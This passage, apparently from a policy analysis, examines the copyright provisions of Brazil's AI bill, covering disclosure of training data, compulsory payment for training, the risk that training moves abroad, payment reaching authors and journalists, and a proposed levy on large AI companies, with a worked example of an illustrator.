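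That would help a researcher who studies where models get their data more than it would help a photographer. If a developer names a huge collection of web images, the photographer still doesn't know whether it contains hers, which she may need to know before she can claim payment or damages. A list of websites would be more useful to a newspaper, which knows its own address, than to a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's pages.

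In a presentation, Morato makes a legal argument for more detailed disclosure. The Constitution gives creators a right to monitor the economic use of their works, and Article 30 of the copyright law requires anyone who reproduces a work to keep records for that purpose. The Millenium institute wants developers to name only the database, because more detail could reveal a startup's data and methods. Branco asks for a similar level of detail, but with a minimum technical standard that would make it harder to publish a vague summary.

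The ministry would also make a distributor responsible for the summary if the developer fails to provide one. This could be useful when a foreign developer offers its model through a company in Brazil.

### Should the rules apply only to generative AI?

In the slides, Branco asks whether Article 62 should cover all AI or only generative AI, and distinguishes technical from expressive uses of a work. Scanning articles to detect spam is a technical use, while training a model to write articles is an expressive use, and the model's output may replace the originals.

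EGEDA, which represents audiovisual producers, proposed limiting Articles 62, 64, 65 and 66 to generative AI. The Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais proposed this limit only for payment for training. Schirru pointed out that other parts of the bill already treat generative AI, startups and open models differently, but the copyright section does not.

A limit is well justified where the concern is substitution, but on its own it could leave some developers worse off. If Articles 64 and 65 no longer applied to other AI, Article 29 of the copyright law still would, and it requires prior permission. The crop-disease startup would not owe the new payment, but it would need every photographer's consent. It would benefit from the limit only if Article 63 were also broadened. Congress would also have to decide what happens when a developer trains a model to classify images and later adapts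 it to generate them.

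## Who would have to pay for training, who would be paid, and would it work?

A commercial developer that cannot mine works for free under Article 63 would have to pay under Article 65. Branco thinks this duty could push training abroad, shut small companies out of the market and leave many authors with nothing. The government has proposed amendments that answer much of his criticism, but they do little for artists whose clients stop hiring them.

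### What Article 65 requires

Any "AI agent", the bill's term for those who develop, distribute or deploy AI systems, would have to pay if it uses protected works for mining, training or development. A developer would owe money for the use itself, even if its product earns nothing and never generates anything like the works. Senator Humberto Costa defended this principle in committee, comparing information to the iron that a metalworks needs, according to Senado Federal's minutes.

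The text that Gandelman attached to her request sets these rules:

- Rights holders must have a real chance to negotiate, either collectively through associations or directly, and they may license their works for free.
- The sum must be reasonable and proportionate. It must take account of factors such as the size of the AI agent and how far the results compete with the original works.
- The parties negotiate freely, within the Civil Code's rules on good faith and on grossly unfair contracts.
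- Only rights holders domiciled in Brazil, or in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection, may charge.
- A rights holder who negotiates directly does not have to wait for later regulation.

Article 65 therefore does scale payment to the size of the company. Schirru told the council that the copyright section made no such distinction, but his slides (Schirru, in *Audiência Pública*) quote the article only up to the rule on negotiation, which comes just before the rule on size. He is right that the section has no exemption, threshold or simplified procedure for small companies. A startup should pay less than Google for the same works, but it would not know how much less until it had negotiated.

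Under the reciprocity rule, a startup in Brazil would have to pay to train on a Brazilian novel, but not on one whose rights holder lives in a country that pays Brazilians nothing. Foreign books could then be cheaper to train on than Brazilian ones.

In his slides, Branco also asks for the fourth paragraph of Article 65 to be revised, but he had no time to explain this request to the deputies. In Gandelman's annex, Article 65 has only two paragraphs. Branco may have used the numbering of another version, or meant Article 63, whose fourth paragraph allows mining to combat copyright infringement.

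The bill is less clear about works that a chatbot looks up while answering a question. Diogo Cortiz, an AI researcher at the Catholic university PUC-SP, told the deputies that most large commercial models now search the web in real time, so a newspaper's article can be used in an answer even if it was never in the training data. Article 62 counts "application" as part of development, which arguably covers this use. Souza acknowledged that the text was not explicit enough, and the government wants to clarify it.

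Payment for live searches may also be easier to calculate. Cortiz's example was ProRata, whose chatbot shows what percentage of an answer came from each source. He said it was very hard to do the same for the works a model was trained on.

### Would training move abroad?

Branco's argument starts from Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, under which the law of the country where an author claims protection determines how far that protection goes. A Brazilian composer who objects to training in another country must complain there, under that country's rules. Some countries allow training on lawfully accessible works without payment, and developers can choose where to train. Branco concludes that if Brazil requires payment, developers will train elsewhere, and Brazil would then import finished models while its authors received nothing.

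The legal part of the argument is sound. The economic part needs evidence that copyright fees would decide where companies train, and Branco named no company that had moved or planned to move for this reason. Electricity, chips and data centres also affect that choice. Most of the country's data processing seems to take place abroad already, without Article 65. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber, mentioned an estimate that 30% takes place in Brazil, and thought the real share was lower.

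João Brant, secretary for digital policies in the president's communications office, replied that training could move abroad under any regulatory model, including an opt-out. Branco agreed entirely but still thought that innovation required flexibility in training. Brant's point holds for works whose owners opt out, since a developer could still use them in a more permissive country. It is weaker where mining is free, because a company that can use most works in Brazil without paying has less reason to leave.

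The government's main answer is an amendment that would require payment for any system on the Brazilian market, even if all the mining and training took place abroad. Souza compared it to data protection laws, which often apply to foreign companies. A developer that sells in Brazil could not avoid the payment by training elsewhere, so the amendment would remove most of the incentive Branco describes.

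Branco had already told the council that applying Brazilian law to training abroad might conflict with international law. The government could reply that it is charging for the sale of a system in Brazil, not for copying in California. But a payment triggered by a sale looks less like copyright and more like a tax. It would also be hard to collect, because rights holders would need to know which works a foreign company had used. Schirru added that distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output, makes the connection to human works harder to establish.

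### Could startups afford to pay?

According to Branco, large companies can license large collections, while startups and non-profits may not be able to. Compulsory licences would then create a barrier to entry and reduce competition for the biggest technology companies. He contrasted these costs with the cost of transparency, which the law can adjust to a company's size. He asked Congress for gradual or differentiated payments, which is close to what Article 65 already says about size. But the article doesn't set a figure, such as a level of revenue below which a company pays nothing.

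Egydio, speaking to the deputies on behalf of the digital journalism association Ajor, said the debate was mainly about rich international companies, not thousands of small Brazilian ones. She suggested a public policy that would license a diverse library of Brazilian content for the small companies to use. This would answer Branco better than a discount, because it would also save startups the work of finding and negotiating with thousands of rights holders.

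Marina Pita, Brant's deputy, argued that the market should set the price. Under her plan, companies would pay in one place, through collective management associations, which would divide the money among their members. The competition authority would watch for abuse. She rejected the claim that this was technically impossible, since digital advertising already targets individuals in milliseconds and streaming services already distribute royalties.

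A streaming service records which songs each listener plays, but a trained model keeps no similar record of the works it uses. The associations would need another way to divide the money, perhaps by the number of works in the training data. That method would depend on what developers disclose.

Pita also recalled Napster, the file-sharing service that tried to license music about 25 years ago and failed because the record companies had the bargaining power. She said rights holders are now the weaker side, so a law has to get the market started. Her argument is convincing for a newspaper negotiating with OpenAI, but a startup that needs a licence from the only association for illustrators would be in much the same position as Napster. Article 65 does not say who sets the price if talks fail. Brant had asked for arbitration that would give the weaker party some bargaining power, which could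 protect small developers as well as small creators.

### Would the money reach authors?

Under Article 65, payment would go to rights holders, and many authors have already transferred their economic rights. Branco accepts that this is correct under copyright law but does not accept that it solves the social problem. The publisher would receive the money even though the author would face competition from the AI output.

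Pita saw no such conflict. She argued that companies and artists earn money from each other, so creative work becomes more valuable when publishers and producers do well. This may help authors negotiating new contracts, but it does nothing for an author who sold all her rights ten years ago. It also depends on companies continuing to buy human work.

The government would give individuals a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer. Individuals and small companies would have to use collective management, while others could also license works directly or as part of a database. Souza pointed out that Brazil has had collective management since 1917, when the composer Chiquinha Gonzaga founded a society for theatre authors. He expected journalists to create their own associations. Schirru objects that collecting societies do not represent all authors, so the plan would also need a way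 to pay people who have never joined one.

Even small sums could matter to some creators. Victor Drummond heads Interartis Brasil, an association of about 3,000 actors, who receive no payment under Brazilian law when their recorded performances are reused. He told the deputies that 1,200 of the actors asked the association for help during the pandemic, many for 600 reais to buy food, and that it could pay only a little over a hundred of them. He regards payment for AI training as compensation, not as an exact price for each use.

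Caio Loures, a member of the council, asked Branco whether the government's proposal would solve the problem. In his clearest concession, Branco said he thought an inalienable right would work for everything authors had already created. Loures also asked whether Congress would have to change the copyright law itself to deal with film, where the law presumes that contributors have assigned their rights to the producer. Branco did not answer that question or say whether the amendment on foreign training would work.

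The proposal is also ambiguous in a way that could defeat its purpose. Souza described the new right as one for natural persons who are rights holders. If that means people who still own their economic rights, an author who has sold hers would get nothing. She would be included under Branco's reading, in which a new right to authorise training belongs to the author, but the amendment should make this explicit.

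### Payment for work that no longer exists to be sold

Branco's hardest objection is that copyright cannot protect works that will never be made. When a company generates a picture instead of hiring a photographer, the photographer loses the fee. Her old photographs may have helped train the system that replaced her.

Souza did not see this as a dilemma. He called lost commissions a negative externality and said that payment for mining and training would resolve it for creative professionals, because they would at least earn something from their past work. But how much creators are paid would have little to do with how much they lose. A photographer with a large archive could be paid even if she keeps her clients, while a beginner who loses her first commissions has no archive to be paid for. Article 65 does make the price depend on competition from AI output, which could raise payments in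 the trades most affected, but still only for existing works.

Branco offered no legal solution either. His slides call for discouraging uses that replace human work, without saying how.

### Journalism and facts

Copyright leaves a gap for newspapers even when there is a work to protect. Branco noted that journalism's greatest cost is finding out the facts, and facts are not protected. A chatbot can report a newspaper's findings in different words and draw away its readers without copying its text.

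Pita replied that journalism also puts facts in context and adds analysis and opinion. Copyright can protect the way a reporter expresses these, but not the discovery that a minister took a bribe. Article 65 would entitle the newspaper to payment for the use of its articles in training, but not necessarily for a summary that contains only the facts.

Souza cited a European Parliament study in which the share of Google searches that ended without a click rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025. The news site Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, then cut 21% of its staff. Souza linked the cuts directly to Google's AI, but Google only introduced its AI summaries widely in 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline in traffic.

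Branco suggested looking beyond copyright to the rules on competition, unfair competition and parasitic use (free-riding on another company's investment). These rules fit the problem better than a right over facts, which would let one newspaper stop others from reporting the same event.

### Schirru's alternative: a levy on large AI companies

Schirru wants large commercial developers to pay for the effect of their systems, regardless of which works they used. He proposes a Cide, a charge the federal government imposes to intervene in a particular part of the economy. A company would owe it for putting a generative system on the market if the output could replace human work. Research and education would be exempt. He suggests a progressive rate but has not settled whether to base the charge on subscriptions or gross revenue.

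The levy would fund public AI research, cultural projects and a basic income for creative workers. Because it does not depend on copying, it would apply equally to a model trained abroad or on synthetic data. The money could also reach people whom Article 65 leaves out, such as a beginner without a catalogue or, if the definition of creative worker is broad enough, a sound technician who owns no copyright. This is the only proposal here that directly addresses lost commissions. However, Schirru describes it as research in progress and does not estimate how much anyone would receive.

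Souza expects AI companies to complain that they would be paying twice. Congress might then keep only the levy, which would probably be low and predictable. He thinks the resulting law would be unconstitutional, because copyright is a fundamental right that not even a constitutional amendment can remove. Pita said copyright is a private right, so its owners could still sue a company that had paid the levy. She said telecommunications companies already contribute to a public fund for film and television and still have to pay for the works they use.

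These objections apply to a levy that replaces copyright. Schirru's levy would exist alongside copyright, with a different trigger and different beneficiaries, and he agreed that it would need a separate law. Souza is mostly concerned about political tactics, and he was willing to discuss a levy once Congress had secured the copyright section. Egydio supports a levy for journalism.

### An illustrator and two developers

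Suppose an illustrator in Recife sold all the economic rights in her drawings to a Brazilian publisher in 2015. A Californian company trains an image generator on her drawings in a country that allows this without payment, then sells subscriptions in Brazil. A startup in São Paulo trains a smaller generator on the same drawings in Brazil.

| Developer | Senate text | With the government's amendments |
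|---|---|---|
| Californian company | Probably pays nobody | Pays the publisher and perhaps the illustrator |
| São Paulo startup | Pays the publisher | Pays the publisher and perhaps the illustrator |

Under the Senate text, the richer company would get the drawings for free, while the startup would have to pay for them, although its size should reduce the price. The illustrator would receive a share of the payment only if her contract with the publisher provides for one.

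The amendments would treat the two developers more equally. The illustrator would be paid through an association if the new right covers authors who have sold their economic rights. Souza did not explain whether the illustrator's payment would come out of the publisher's share or be paid in addition to it. If it is additional, the startup would pay more, so addressing Branco's concern about authors would worsen the problem he sees for startups.

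If a local bakery then uses either generator to design its packaging instead of hiring her, neither version gives her anything for the lost job. Schirru's levy might give her something through the basic income. The Californian company would be far more likely than the startup to pay that levy.

### What happens if Congress drops the section?

The Chamber could avoid these choices by deleting the copyright section. Gandelman, who chairs the copyright committee of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, warned in July 2026 that deletion would endanger rights that the Constitution and treaties guarantee. Her text asks the institute to study the matter and is not an opinion the institute has adopted.

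Deletion would leave the present copyright law in force, including the need for prior permission. Rights holders would formally have a stronger right than under Article 65, since they could refuse without opting out. But developers would not have to disclose their training data, and many rights holders need that disclosure before they can prove a claim. Universities would lose the free mining that Article 63 allows. Developers in Brazil would lose a legal way to use works by paying for them, while those that train abroad would gain the most.

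Drummond called the Senate's text a middle way and said that strictly applying the current law could produce millions of lawsuits. Judges would first have to decide whether training uses a work at all. In 2025 Branco told the deputies he did not know whether a developer uses the work or only data extracted from it. Drummond pointed to the last item in Article 29, which covers any kind of use "that may come to be invented". By August 2026 Branco agreed that the current law contains no permission for training, but a court could still consider whether training uses the work.

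*Folha*'s lawsuit against OpenAI could have set an early precedent in Brazil. Brant said in September 2025 that the newspaper had been seeking an agreement when OpenAI stopped replying to its emails, and that the company was still crawling its site 45,000 times a month despite the paywall. The two sides then settled, so the case set no precedent. A large newspaper can afford to sue until it gets an offer, but a lawsuit would probably cost the illustrator in Recife more than she could earn by licensing her drawings.
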